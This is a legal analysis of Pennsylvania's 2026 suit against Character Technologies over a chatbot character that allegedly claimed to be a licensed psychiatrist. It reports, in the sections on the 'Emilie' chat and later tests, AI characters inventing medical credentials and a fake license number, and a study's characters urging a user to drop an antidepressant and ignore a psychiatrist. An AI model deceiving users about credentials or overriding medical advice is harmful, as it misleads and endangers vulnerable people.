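# Whether an AI Chatbot Can Unlawfully Practice Medicine Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act

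## What did the Board of Medicine allege, and what has happened in the case?

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine (the Board), which licenses the state's medical doctors, filed *Commonwealth v. Character Technologies, Inc.* on May 1, 2026, accusing the company of practicing medicine without a license. Character Technologies owns and runs Character.AI, a website and app on which people chat with AI characters. According to the Board, a state investigator opened a chat with a character called "Emilie" and received messages stating that "she" was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania, along with an invalid license number.

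The Board sued under the Medical Practice Act (the Act), Pennsylvania's 1985 law on licensing medical doctors, which forbids unlicensed persons from practicing medicine or presenting themselves as authorized to practice it. The question in the case is whether a company can break that law through text its software generates. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on this question, and the facts remained allegations.

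The case is No. 220 MD 2026 in Commonwealth Court, which hears many suits by and against the state government. It began with the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the equivalent of a complaint in other courts. "In equity" means the Board is seeking an order to stop conduct, not money. The petition is short, with 38 numbered paragraphs and one count.

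### How Character.AI works

Character.AI runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The Pennsylvania Department of State lists books, articles, code and social media posts among the usual training material. General-purpose assistants run on the same kind of model, but Character.AI adds personas, most of which its users write.

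To create a character, a user names it and describes who it is supposed to be. The company's model then generates the character's side of every conversation to fit that description. Users can also publish their characters for others to chat with, according to Giella's short profile of the service in Newsweek, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A stranger can then find a character by searching for a word.

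The authorship of the character's replies is unusual. The person who wrote the description chose the role, the company trained and operates the model, and the user steers the conversation with questions, but none of them typed the replies.

Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. According to the petition, it has more than 20 million monthly active users worldwide, a figure from the company's blog, and more than 18 million user-made characters, a figure from a statistics website. The basic service is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription provides priority access and shorter waits.

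### The task force and the earlier complaint

The Board is part of the Pennsylvania Department of State, which is unrelated to the federal department of the same name. The Department employs the investigators and lawyers who brought this case. In February 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro announced that the Department would also look for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The resulting task force has 12 members, according to *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's May 5 press release announcing the suit. Its members evaluate whether AI companion products amount to unlicensed practice under existing law and whether licensed professionals are using such products improperly. At the same time, the Department opened a complaint form, a hotline and an email address for residents to report chatbots.

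Little else about the task force is public. White reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA, that all 12 members are Department employees, and that the Department did not answer when asked for their names or how it had picked them. The complaint line had received 18 complaints by early May, but it is unclear whether any of them concerned Character.AI. A Department spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint was "confidential", which suggests that somebody had complained. Shapiro told CNN that his administration had "challenged" the Department to test the technology and see what risks it posed, which could also be true.

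Advocates had raised this legal theory well before the task force existed. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, led a coalition that sent a formal complaint to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board, their counterparts in the District of Columbia, and the Federal Trade Commission. According to the group's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws*, the coalition accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar tool, of enabling "therapy" characters that impersonated licensed therapists, gave made-up license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The coalition called this the unlicensed practice of medicine. One of the signatories was Bucks County Consumer Protection, a county office in Pennsylvania. The Board's petition does not mention the complaint, but its central fact is a fabricated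 license number, a practice the coalition had reported to regulators almost a year earlier.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, had already sued the company in January 2026 under consumer protection and privacy law, over harm to minors. News From The States notes that Coleman and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, had both signed a letter in December 2025 warning AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output. Pennsylvania's case is based on a licensing statute instead, and the Department's own lawyers are running it, not the attorney general's. Using the licensing statute narrows what the state has to prove and ties the case to a law about who may call themselves a doctor.

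### The conversation with "Emilie"

The Pennsylvania Department of State's allegations come from one investigator's use of Character.AI. The Department alleges that a Professional Conduct Investigator, an employee who investigates misconduct in the licensed professions, created a free account from Harrisburg with his state email address. He set up his own character to interact with others, then searched for "psychiatry," which brought up a large number of characters.

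He picked "Emilie", whose profile read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." This text appeared before he asked anything, so it is the only piece of evidence that his questions did not prompt. The petition does not identify who wrote it. In a client note on the case, the law firm Dechert describes Emilie as a user-created character, which fits how the platform works.

The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character, Emilie, brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could do the assessment herself, to see if medication might help. Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

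According to the petition, the character's messages then described a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice, and full registration as a specialist in psychiatry with the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, his home state, the character replied that Emilie was also licensed there and had done "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave the license number PS306189. The Department alleges that this is not a valid number for practicing medicine and surgery in Pennsylvania.

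The chatbot claimed to have a Pennsylvania license in answer to a direct question from someone who was testing the system. The claim was still false, and a patient checking up on a doctor might well ask the same question. But one conversation cannot show how often ordinary users receive such a claim, or whether they would receive it without asking.

Some evidence on that point comes from a journalist, White (2026), who repeated the exercise on other services in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, starting from a list of 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots. He chose a ready-made doctor character or, where he had to, wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania license number when he prompted them for one. The test was informal, and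 White, like the investigator, was trying to get this result. It cannot establish how common such answers are, but it does show that Emilie was not the only chatbot that would invent a license number on request when cast as a doctor.

According to the petition, the platform showed approximately 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by April 17, 2026. The petition does not define "interactions," and one user could account for many of them, so the figure is not a count of people. It also doesn't show how many users were in Pennsylvania, how many brought a real medical problem, or how many were playing out a story.

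### What the petition pleads and what it leaves out

The Board makes one claim based on these facts, that Character Technologies engaged in the unlawful practice of medicine. It argues in a few paragraphs that using the title "psychiatrist" to present oneself as authorized to practice is unauthorized practice, and so is giving a false license number. Because Character Technologies has no Pennsylvania medical license, the Board concludes that the company broke the Act and asks the court to order it to stop.

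The petition describes the company's role in two ways. In one paragraph, the company practices medicine "by allowing" a character to talk with the public while presenting itself as a licensed doctor, which makes the company a host that failed to prevent something. In another, it does so "through the use of" its AI system, which makes the character the company's instrument. The Board does not choose between these descriptions, nor does it allege that anyone at the company wrote or reviewed Emilie's profile or knew of the character before the suit.

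The Board names no injured user, but the Act allows a court to forbid unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was harmed. The Board alleges that the character "mentioned depression" and offered an assessment, but gives no further account of the symptoms. It does not allege a completed diagnosis, a prescription, or a consultation fee. The petition gives no date for the conversation and attaches no transcript, so the court has only the lines that the Department's lawyers chose to quote. An investigator, William C. King, verified the allegations to the best of his knowledge, subject to the penalties for false statements to authorities.

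The petition's largest gap is that it does not mention the disclaimers Character.AI displays in its chats, which say that its characters are fictional. It does not argue that these notices were missing, hard to see or contradicted by Emilie's messages. A plaintiff does not have to plead the other side's defense, and the Board may have judged that the Act makes the notices irrelevant. But they are central to the company's public statements.

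A Character.AI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026) that the characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play, and that prominent disclaimers in every chat warn users that a character is not a real person or a source of professional advice. The company declined to comment on the lawsuit.

Some public accounts describe the suit more broadly than the petition does. Levy (2026), covering the filing for the Associated Press, wrote of "chatbots" that hold themselves out as doctors, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's press release described several characters that had claimed to be licensed professionals. The petition alleges generally that the site has characters purporting to be health care professionals, but it gives details for only one. The press release also refers to bots "providing medical advice",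 whereas the petition never describes anything in the chat as advice. The state announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the conduct while the case is pending, but the petition requests only a final order to cease and desist. A request for a temporary order would normally come in a separate application.

### The case since May 2026

A notice with the petition gave Character Technologies 30 days from service to respond. The Department's chief counsel certified on May 1 that she had served the company by certified mail in Redwood City, California, and through its registered agent in Delaware. If service went smoothly, the deadline was around the start of June, though parties often agree to extend such deadlines.

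Searches of news reports and legal commentary on December 6, 2026 found no sign that the company had responded in court, and no hearing, ruling or settlement. The company could have filed an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or preliminary objections, Pennsylvania's counterpart of a motion to dismiss, to argue that the suit fails even if every alleged fact is true. It could also have tried to remove (transfer) the case to federal court. Dechert, writing about a month after the suit was filed, also reported no further steps. The searches did not cover the Commonwealth Court's docket, so they could have missed a routine filing that no journalist or law firm wrote about.

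The defendant, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would wind the platform down if it found none. The bankruptcy case, number 26-11603, is before a federal court in Delaware, which approved rules for an auction on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

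A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor. Federal law exempts suits by government agencies to enforce their police or regulatory power, and a licensing board's suit for an injunction appears to qualify. No known decision applies this exemption to the Board's suit, and it is unclear whether the Board has continued the case in Commonwealth Court since October.

Pennsylvania has also sought some of the same goals in the Delaware bankruptcy court. Two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of 40 attorneys general submitted a notice asking the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). Pennsylvania signed the notice. According to the trade site Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states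 described the Board's May 1 action, reported that they had negotiated with the company over safety terms but "could not reach agreement", and listed conditions for any buyer. One condition was the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. This would go further than the Board's petition, since it covers three professions and would apply to the new owner. But the notice is not a lawsuit and binds nobody; it only reserves the states' right to object. By November the coalition had turned to user data, and Giella lists Pennsylvania among the 41 states that opposed selling it.

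On December 2 the company announced two winning bidders in its auction, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. An affiliate of The Walt Disney Company will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The platform's buyer intends to keep the service running, and adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Any doctor characters still on the site would presumably pass to the new owner. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around December 31, 2026. Once the platform sale closes, the only respondent in the Board's suit would no longer run the platform on which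 the investigator found Emilie.

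## What does the Medical Practice Act forbid?

The Act bans practicing medicine without a license in one section and posing as licensed in another, which complicates the Board's case. The Board sued under section 422.38, which covers practicing medicine and attempting to offer to practice it, but the ban on posing as a doctor is in section 422.10. (Court opinions call these sections 38 and 10, their numbers in the Act as passed.) The Board's case is easiest to make if posing as a doctor is itself a way of practicing medicine. Pennsylvania's highest court came close to that view in 1918, but the present Act's wording makes it harder to defend.

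### How the Act defines medicine

Section 422.2 of the Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines "medicine and surgery" as the art and science that aims to cure disease and preserve human health. This includes "the practice of the healing art with or without drugs" but not healing by prayer or other spiritual means. The section defines the "healing arts" as the science and skill of "diagnosis and treatment in any manner whatsoever" of a disease or ailment of the human body.

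These definitions do not require a drug, a physical examination or an in-person meeting. In practice, courts look for something like diagnosis or treatment, because "the preservation of the health of man", taken literally, could cover a swimming teacher's work.

Under the Act, a "medical doctor" is an individual who holds one of six kinds of license from the Board. A degree or a license from elsewhere is not enough, so a psychiatrist registered only in London does not qualify.

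Section 422.38 of the Act forbids unlicensed practice "as such practice is defined in this act", but the Act has no separate definition of "practice". The two sides can therefore point to different sections as the definition.

### Four kinds of forbidden conduct

Section 422.10, which appears in the Pennsylvania Statutes as *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery*, forbids anyone but a medical doctor to do any of four things:

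- practice medicine and surgery
- purport to practice medicine and surgery
- hold forth as authorized to practice through use of a title
- otherwise hold forth as authorized to practice

To prove that someone practiced medicine, the state must show conduct that meets the definition, usually diagnosing or treating somebody. It does not matter what the person claimed to be. A man who tells his neighbors he has no license and then treats their pneumonia has practiced medicine.

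Whether someone purports to practice medicine depends on how the conduct appears. Suppose a man in a white coat listens to a stranger's chest through a broken stethoscope and tells her that her lungs are clear. He might argue that he diagnosed nothing, but he presented the exam as medical care. The state would have to prove that he presented it that way, but not that he provided any real care.

To prove holding forth, the state has to show that the person claimed to be legally allowed to practice, even if no patient was involved. Someone who falsely puts "M.D." on a dating profile has arguably held forth as a doctor without practicing or purporting to practice. The Act lists titles such as "physician", "doctor of medicine" and "doctor of a designated disease", along with their abbreviations, but says the list is not exhaustive. "Psychiatrist" is not on it, so the Board would have to rely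 on the open-ended wording or argue that a psychiatrist is a physician of a designated disease. The ban on "otherwise" holding forth covers claims made without a title, such as displaying a forged certificate or giving a made-up license number.

All four bans apply "except as authorized or exempted in this act". The Act's section headings, which NATA's *PA Athletic Training Code (Certification)* reproduces, suggest that these exceptions cover groups such as clinical clerks (medical students working in hospitals), federal medical personnel, osteopaths and other health care practitioners. None of the headings refers to software, fiction or entertainment.

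### Intent, payment, deception and reliance

Neither section 422.10 nor section 422.38 contains a word such as "knowingly" or "willfully". The Act's criminal provision, *Penalties* in the Pennsylvania Statutes, does not mention a state of mind either. It makes any violation of the Act a third-degree misdemeanor, punishable for a first violation by a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both. A criminal court might still require some proof of a guilty mind, as courts sometimes do when a statute does not mention one. The argument for requiring that proof is weaker against the Board, which is seeking an order to stop, not a conviction.

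The verbs may still require some intent, because it is hard to hold oneself forth as a doctor by accident. If a database error puts "M.D." after a nurse's name on a hospital website, the nurse has claimed nothing. Whether the hospital has is debatable, and the Act does not settle such cases.

A free service can also break the Act, because its bans on unlicensed medicine contain no rule about payment. Legislators evidently knew how to write one, since Pennsylvania's separate 1929 law on midwives covers both people who attend a birth "for hire" and those who make a practice of attending births for free.

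A person can practice medicine unlawfully while being honest about having no license. A claim to be authorized breaks the Act only if it is false, which it is whenever the speaker has no license. The Act does not require anyone to have believed the claim or acted on it, but the speaker must actually be making one. An actor who announces on stage that he is a doctor has used a title the Act lists, but no sensible court would find that he held himself forth as licensed. Since the Act has no exception for fiction, this limit has to come from the ordinary meaning of "hold forth".

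Section 422.38, which the Pennsylvania Statutes title *Injunctions against unlawful practice* (1985), does not require proof of harm either.

### The 1911 law and the drugless healers

Pennsylvania was regulating doctors by 1893, but most of the older decisions concern a law of June 3, 1911. From the start of 1912, it barred people without a license from practicing medicine and surgery or presenting themselves as practitioners. It also barred them from using the title of doctor of medicine or "doctor of any specific disease", diagnosing or treating disease, signing a death certificate, or claiming to be able to do these things. A state Bureau of Medical Education and Licensure, the forerunner of the Board, issued the licenses.

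According to its preamble, the law was meant to protect the public from incompetent physicians and surgeons by allowing only qualified ones to practice. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania later described the purpose in terms closer to the present dispute, holding that the law's only aim was "to confine the right to invite public confidence" as a medical doctor to people whom the state had examined and licensed.

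Many of the early defendants were healers who used their hands instead of drugs and argued that their work was not medicine. One was Byrd, a chiropractor in Somerset County whose window sign read "Dr. R. L. Byrd, Chiropractic". He had applied for a license twice and failed the examinations. He argued that he did not diagnose or treat disease as the medical schools understood it, but only found displaced nerves and released them. In *Commonwealth v. Byrd* (1916), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, an appeals court, upheld his conviction and called this argument "an ingenious play on words". It acknowledged that courts should read criminal laws narrowly, but not so narrowly as to defeat the legislature's obvious intention. One case database marks *Byrd* as overruled, though the Superior Court was still citing it with approval in 1931.

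The most important of these cases involved J. A. Seibert, a "neuropath" in Philadelphia who claimed to cure disease by regulating the blood supply through the nerves. He pressed and rubbed the affected parts, charged a fee for each treatment and used no drugs. The Superior Court was the first to uphold his conviction, in its *Commonwealth v. Seibert* decision (1918), explaining that many licensed doctors had also cut back on drugs and relied on diet, exercise or a change of climate. The court added that a physician who only consults or diagnoses, and leaves treatment to others, is still practicing medicine. On that reasoning, someone could practice medicine entirely through conversation. The court also described the law as covering physical and mental ailments, which matters for psychiatry because the present Act refers only to ailments "of the human body".

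Seibert appealed again and lost. In *Commonwealth v. Seibert* (1918), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania defined "medicine" broadly as the whole art of healing, with or without drugs. It then wrote that Seibert "engaged in the practice of medicine, that is, he held himself out" as skilled in healing, which is the most useful sentence in the opinion for the Board today. The court's evidence was the sign outside his office, which called him "Dr." and so invited sick people to trust him.

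Three years later, the Superior Court repeated that sentence in *Commonwealth v. Read* (1921). Read had sold patent medicines, herbs and tonics in Philadelphia for thirty years. He advertised as "Doctor Read, Specialist", although his doctorate was in philosophy and he had received it by mail. His signs promised free advice, and he charged only for his remedies. The court held that a person who presents himself as competent to prescribe is practicing medicine, even if he charges only for his own product.

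These opinions seem to equate posing as a doctor with practicing medicine, but every defendant had done more than pose. Seibert treated patients for a fee. Read felt patients' pulses, looked at their tongues and chose a remedy, and the court noted that he "not only held himself out as a physician" but also prescribed. The judges therefore never had to decide whether falsely claiming to be a doctor would by itself count as practice.

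They also had little reason to separate the two, because the 1911 law banned both in the same sentence and a defendant who did either was guilty. But prosecutors did separate them. In *Commonwealth v. Martindell* (1923), a jury convicted a chiropractor on distinct counts of practicing medicine, holding himself out as a practitioner and diagnosing disease. He had treated a child with appendicitis for three days, until the child died. Martindell said a lawyer for the chiropractors' association had told him the law did not apply to chiropractors. The Superior Court said the advice was wrong and was no defense.

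The same court confirmed in *Commonwealth v. Howard C. Long* (1930) that the law applied to healers who did any of the things on the list without a license. Even *Seibert* fits this pattern, because the justices explained near the end of their opinion that the specific charge against Seibert was holding himself forth as a practitioner, and that "It was of this offense he was convicted". They described holding out as a separate offense, which makes it less likely that they meant the earlier "that is" to define practice.

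Of the defendants, Harvey Allison used the words closest to Emilie's. His state license allowed him to treat people with herbs and massage, but only at the request of an authorized practitioner. When a patient's mother asked what kind of doctor he was, he replied, "I am a medical doctor like all other doctors." He had examined her daughter, diagnosed influenza and supplied medicine, and the daughter later died. In *Commonwealth v. Allison* (1931), the Superior Court separately found enough evidence that he had assumed the title, that he had held himself forth, and that he had practiced. It also put the burden of producing a license on the defendant. Allison carried on, and he lost his third appeal in *Commonwealth v. Allison* (1944), in which the Superior Court called him "a quack of the worst sort".

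Under the 1911 law, courts counted almost any diagnosis or treatment as practicing medicine, whatever the method. A sign, a newspaper advertisement, the title "Dr." or a spoken claim could show that someone was holding themselves out as a practitioner. Healers could violate the law even if they sincerely believed in the treatment or had a narrow specialty.

Pennsylvania passed a new Medical Practice Act in 1974 and the present one in 1985. The 1985 definition of "medicine and surgery" is so close to the one in *Seibert* that the drafters probably took it from there, directly or through an earlier statute. But the rule on holding out changed. Under the 1911 law, a person could break the rule by holding himself forth as "a practitioner", and a sign advertising skill could be enough. The present Act forbids holding oneself forth "as authorized to practice". A healer who advertises remarkable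 cures but openly admits to having no license would have broken the older rule but probably does not break the present one, though treating anybody would still be unlawful practice.

### The Goslin case

The main modern decision is about Diane Goslin, a midwife who delivered babies at home for Amish and other families in central Pennsylvania. She was not a nurse, had no state license, and told clients she was not a licensed nurse-midwife. The Board charged her with practicing medicine and with holding herself out as authorized to practice it. It concluded that she had practiced medicine but had not held herself out as a doctor. It ordered her to stop and fined her $10,000 for practicing medicine without a license and $1,000 for practicing midwifery without one.

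Goslin asked the Commonwealth Court to suspend the order while she appealed. In *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (2007), Judge James Gardner Colins deferred to the Board's expertise and left the ban in place, but he suspended the fines, which he found "unconscionable". Summarizing section 10, he wrote that only medical doctors may practice or purport to practice medicine, and that otherwise "such activities constitute the unlawful practice of medicine". This helps the Board now because it makes purporting to practice medicine a kind of unlawful practice. But it was a passing summary by a single judge, and nothing in the case depended on it.

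The full court reversed the Board's order the next year in *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (2008). The court reasoned that midwifery cannot be medicine under section 10, which lets only medical doctors practice medicine. The Act lets licensed nurse-midwives practice midwifery, so if midwifery were medicine, every nurse-midwife would be breaking the law. The Board had found only that Goslin practiced midwifery. Four of the seven judges joined this reasoning in full.

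Judge Doris Smith-Ribner dissented in *Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* and would have upheld the Board on this point. She listed Goslin's hemoglobin tests, Pap tests and newborn examinations, and argued that deciding which pregnancies were normal required diagnosis. She also thought the court should defer to a board made up largely of doctors, and that the public needed protection whether or not the midwife charged a fee.

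*Goslin* shows that the Commonwealth Court, which is also hearing the Character Technologies case, will not automatically accept the Board's view of what counts as practicing medicine. The court may defer to the Board even less in Character Technologies, where the Board is only one side in a lawsuit. In *Goslin*, the Board had held a proceeding and issued a decision for the court to review.

Two footnotes in the majority opinion matter more for the present case than its holding on midwifery. One concerns the 1929 midwife law, which has separate sections on practicing midwifery without a certificate and on advertising as a midwife. The Board had found that Goslin violated the first section by holding herself out as a midwife. The court noted that only the second section makes holding out unlawful. Character Technologies could make a very similar argument about sections 422.38 and 422.10.

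The other footnote favors the Board. The court observed that the Act does not let the Board fine someone for holding herself out as a nurse-midwife, but added that section 38 makes it unlawful to "attempt to offer to practice" as one without a license. The judges seem to have thought this phrase could cover at least some people who pose as professionals. Neither footnote was necessary to the result, so neither binds a later court.

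Other modern decisions on unlicensed practice are less helpful because they involve hands-on work. Colins's opinion describes a 1996 ruling against a man who did dental work in an Amish community. The state veterinary association's (PAVMA's) *Scope of Practice* alert describes a more recent ruling against a chiropractor who treated animals. I found no Pennsylvania decision in which a court forbade someone to practice medicine under section 422.38 solely because that person claimed to be a doctor.

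### Is posing as a doctor "practice"?

The petition's one count alleges a violation of section 422.38. To explain what that section forbids, the Pennsylvania Department of State quotes all of section 422.10 and calls it the Act's definition of "unauthorized practice". This reading lets the Board treat a title and a false license number as practice. If section 422.10 does not define practice, the Board may have described a violation of that section while suing under section 422.38.

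Character Technologies has a strong argument from the text. The phrase "as such practice is defined in this act" most naturally refers to the definitions in section 422.2, which describe medicine in terms of healing and several other licensed fields, such as respiratory care and orthotics, by the work involved. Section 422.10 lists forbidden conduct and does not look like a definition. Its first item is to "practice medicine and surgery", so reading the list as a definition of practice would make it circular. And if practicing already included holding forth, the rest of the list would be unnecessary.

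The Act's penalties are also consistent with the company's reading. Anyone who violates any provision commits a misdemeanor, but the Board may fine an unlicensed person only if that person "practices". Under the company's reading, a prosecutor could still charge someone with a crime for posing as a doctor, but the legislature would have given the Board fewer powers over posing than over actual practice.

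The company could also point to Pennsylvania's Professional Nursing Law. Its injunction section, *Injunction or other process* (1985), forbids people to practice nursing without a license, attempt to offer to practice it, or "hold himself or herself forth as a licensed dietitian-nutritionist". The law's provision on fines, *63 Pa. Stat. § 223* (1951), also covers both practicing and holding forth. The company could argue that legislators wrote holding forth into a statute when they wanted to cover it, and that they did not write it into section 422.38.

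This comparison is weaker than it first appears. The words about dietitians probably date from 2002, when the legislature amended both nursing provisions, so they are poor evidence of what legislators meant in 1985. The injunction section also protects only the dietitian's title and lets unlicensed people give nutrition advice, so the drafters had to mention holding forth to cover dietitians at all. The sentences that allow a court to issue an order refer only to "the unlawful practice of nursing". Read strictly, they would let the nursing board stop a fake nurse but not a fake dietitian, even though the same section makes the fake dietitian's conduct unlawful. Either the legislature intended that odd result, or it used "unlawful practice" loosely for everything the section forbids. The loose reading would help the Board of Medicine.

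The wording of section 422.38 was probably not tailored to medicine. On December 20, 1985, the legislature also passed the nursing section and a nearly identical one for osteopaths, *63 Pa. Stat. § 271.16b* (1985). The podiatry law's *Injunction or other process* follows the same pattern. The drafters seem to have used a standard form, so it would be a mistake to assume that they considered section 422.10 carefully and chose to omit "holding forth." The company can still argue that the section should be read according to its words, even if they came from a standard form.

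The Board's best argument starts with section 422.38, which refers to practice as the Act defines it, although the Act never defines the word by itself. The only section titled "Unauthorized practice" is section 422.10, and that title covers all four kinds of conduct, including holding forth. This suggests that holding forth counts as practice. A title is weak evidence of meaning, but *Seibert* supports the same reading, and the court that decided it binds the Commonwealth Court. If the 1985 legislature borrowed the definition of medicine from *Seibert*, it may also have expected judges to keep that opinion's understanding of practice. The company would answer that the legislature adopted the definition but still listed holding forth separately.

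The Board can also argue from the law's purpose. If a licensing law exists to control who may ask the public to trust them as a doctor, it would be strange if the Board had to wait until an impostor treats someone. The Board does not need to show an injury, which suggests that the legislature wanted it to be able to act early.

The company's reading of the words is better, and the Board's case would face some difficulty if it depended on treating every false claim to be a doctor as practice. But section 422.38 also forbids an "attempt to offer to practice", and the Board does not need *Seibert* to rely on that ban. Someone offers to practice by proposing to diagnose or treat another person, and an attempt does not require a completed offer.

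This does not cover everyone who holds forth as a doctor. The man with "M.D." on his dating profile, for example, has not offered care. A healer who says "I'm not a doctor, but I can cure your flu" has offered to practice without holding forth. Someone who claims to be a doctor and offers to assess a patient does both, as the Board alleges Emilie's messages did. The text is less clear about court orders, because the sentence that authorizes them mentions only "unlawful practice" and not attempts to offer it. But the ban on those attempts is in the same section, under the same title, and a court could easily read "unlawful practice" as covering both.

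The petition quotes the words "attempt to offer to practice" but makes no argument from them. Its specific allegations of unlawful conduct concern the title and the license number, and it mentions the proposed assessment only as background. The Board would have a stronger case if it argued that the assessment was an offer to practice medicine, with the claimed license as evidence that the offer was medical.

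## Did the chatbot's words amount to practicing medicine or claiming a license?

The Board has strong evidence that the character "Emilie" claimed to be a licensed doctor, but little evidence that the chat included diagnosis or treatment. It is harder to say whether a fictional character's claim counts as a claim under the Act when the site labels everything its characters say as fiction.

### Matching the messages to the Act

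The Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that the chatbot made seven statements, quoting some and paraphrasing others. The table matches them to the four bans in section 422.10 and to the ban in section 422.38 on attempting to offer to practice.

| Pleaded statement | Closest ban | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." | Holding forth through a title; purporting to practice | Good, though a user probably wrote it |
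| The character "mentioned depression" | Practicing medicine | Poor, because the exact words are missing |
| The character asked if the investigator wanted to book an assessment | Purporting to practice; attempting to offer to practice | Fair, but no assessment followed |
| "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." | Holding forth through a title; attempting to offer to practice | Good on the title, fair on the offer |
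| A London medical degree, seven years of practice and British registration | Otherwise holding forth | Partial, because it claims authority in another country |
| "I actually am licensed in PA" | Otherwise holding forth | Very good |
| License number PS306189 | Otherwise holding forth | Very good, as support for the claimed license |

The claimed license is the Board's best evidence. In a conversation about depression and medication, "licensed in PA" almost certainly refers to psychiatric care, and the number made the claim more specific. The law firm Cooley writes that each of the claimed credentials could serve as evidence of holding out, and that a platform may break the law without delivering any clinical care. But Cooley treats sections 422.10 and 422.38 as a single rule, so it does not address the argument that the Board sued under the wrong one.

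The British credentials add less to the case that the chatbot claimed a Pennsylvania license, because a psychiatrist who truthfully says she is registered in London is not claiming a right to practice in Pennsylvania. They mostly made the chatbot's later claim about Pennsylvania easier to believe.

The character brought up the assessment without being asked, which helps the Board show an offer. But its next message, "Well technically, I could," describes an ability without quite proposing to use it. The petition also leaves out whether the investigator accepted and what the assessment would have involved.

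The Board may be neglecting a useful argument, that the character purported to practice medicine. Its petition alleges that the character "purports to hold a license", whereas the Act forbids purporting to practice. A profile that calls the reader a patient, followed by a question about booking an assessment, resembles the start of a doctor's appointment, and the argument would work even without any mention of a license.

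### Is "psychiatrist" a title under the Act?

The petition accuses the company of using "the title Psychiatrist", but that word doesn't appear in any of the lines it quotes from the site. The profile reads "Doctor of psychiatry", and the later message reads "as a Doctor". The difference probably helps the Board, because "doctor of psychiatry" is closer in form than "psychiatrist" to two titles on the Act's list, "doctor of medicine" and "doctor of a designated disease". It still isn't an exact match, since psychiatry is a branch of medicine, not a disease.

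"Psychiatrist" would probably count as well, because courts usually read an open-ended list like the Act's as covering things similar to its examples. Those examples are all names for physicians, and a psychiatrist is a physician who specializes in mental illness. The company could object that breaking the Act is a crime, so the legislature should have named every title it meant to forbid. If a court agreed, the Board could still invoke the ban on "otherwise" holding forth.

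The title "psychologist" is different because psychologists are not medical doctors. The Pennsylvania State Board of Psychology licenses them, and a regulation in the Pennsylvania Code reserves the title for people with a current license.

This distinction could matter because the "PS" in PS306189 looks like an abbreviation for psychology. Searches turned up no official list of license prefixes to confirm that psychologists' numbers start with PS. The petition alleges only that the number is not valid "to practice medicine and surgery", which would be true even of a real psychologist's license number.

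If the prefix does belong to psychologists, the company could argue that the chatbot claimed a license from a different board. That argument is weak because the chatbot would still have claimed to be a psychiatrist. The profile advertised a doctor of psychiatry, and the investigator had just asked about medication.

### How close did the chat come to medical care?

Like the state's press release, Governor Shapiro's account of the conversation goes further than the petition. In a CNN interview excerpted in the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*, he said that the chatbot "within just a few minutes, was dispensing medical advice" and that the information was "really dangerous". The Board has not alleged this, though it could seek to add such advice to the petition if the full transcript contains any.

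The allegation in the petition that comes closest to a diagnosis is that Emilie "mentioned depression". If the message was "You have depression", it was arguably a diagnosis, and under the older Pennsylvania cases a physician who only diagnoses is practicing medicine, but a message like "Many people with depression feel this way" would be closer to what one might read in a leaflet. The Department's lawyers had the transcript and paraphrased this line while quoting others, which suggests that it was not an outright diagnosis.

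Other characters on the same site have gone much further. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a study by two consumer groups, tested four therapist characters and one psychiatrist character on Character.AI. A researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with the antidepressant Prozac, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

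According to its profile, the psychiatrist character could "provide a diagnosis" and "offer treatment options". When the user first suggested stopping Prozac, in the 56th message, the chatbot warned of withdrawal and relapse and recommended talking to a psychiatrist. About 90 messages later, it praised the user's decision to stop, offered to help with a gradual reduction and asked about missed doses. One of the therapist characters gave specific doses and a weekly schedule for reducing them. When the user mentioned that a psychiatrist considered the drug helpful, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

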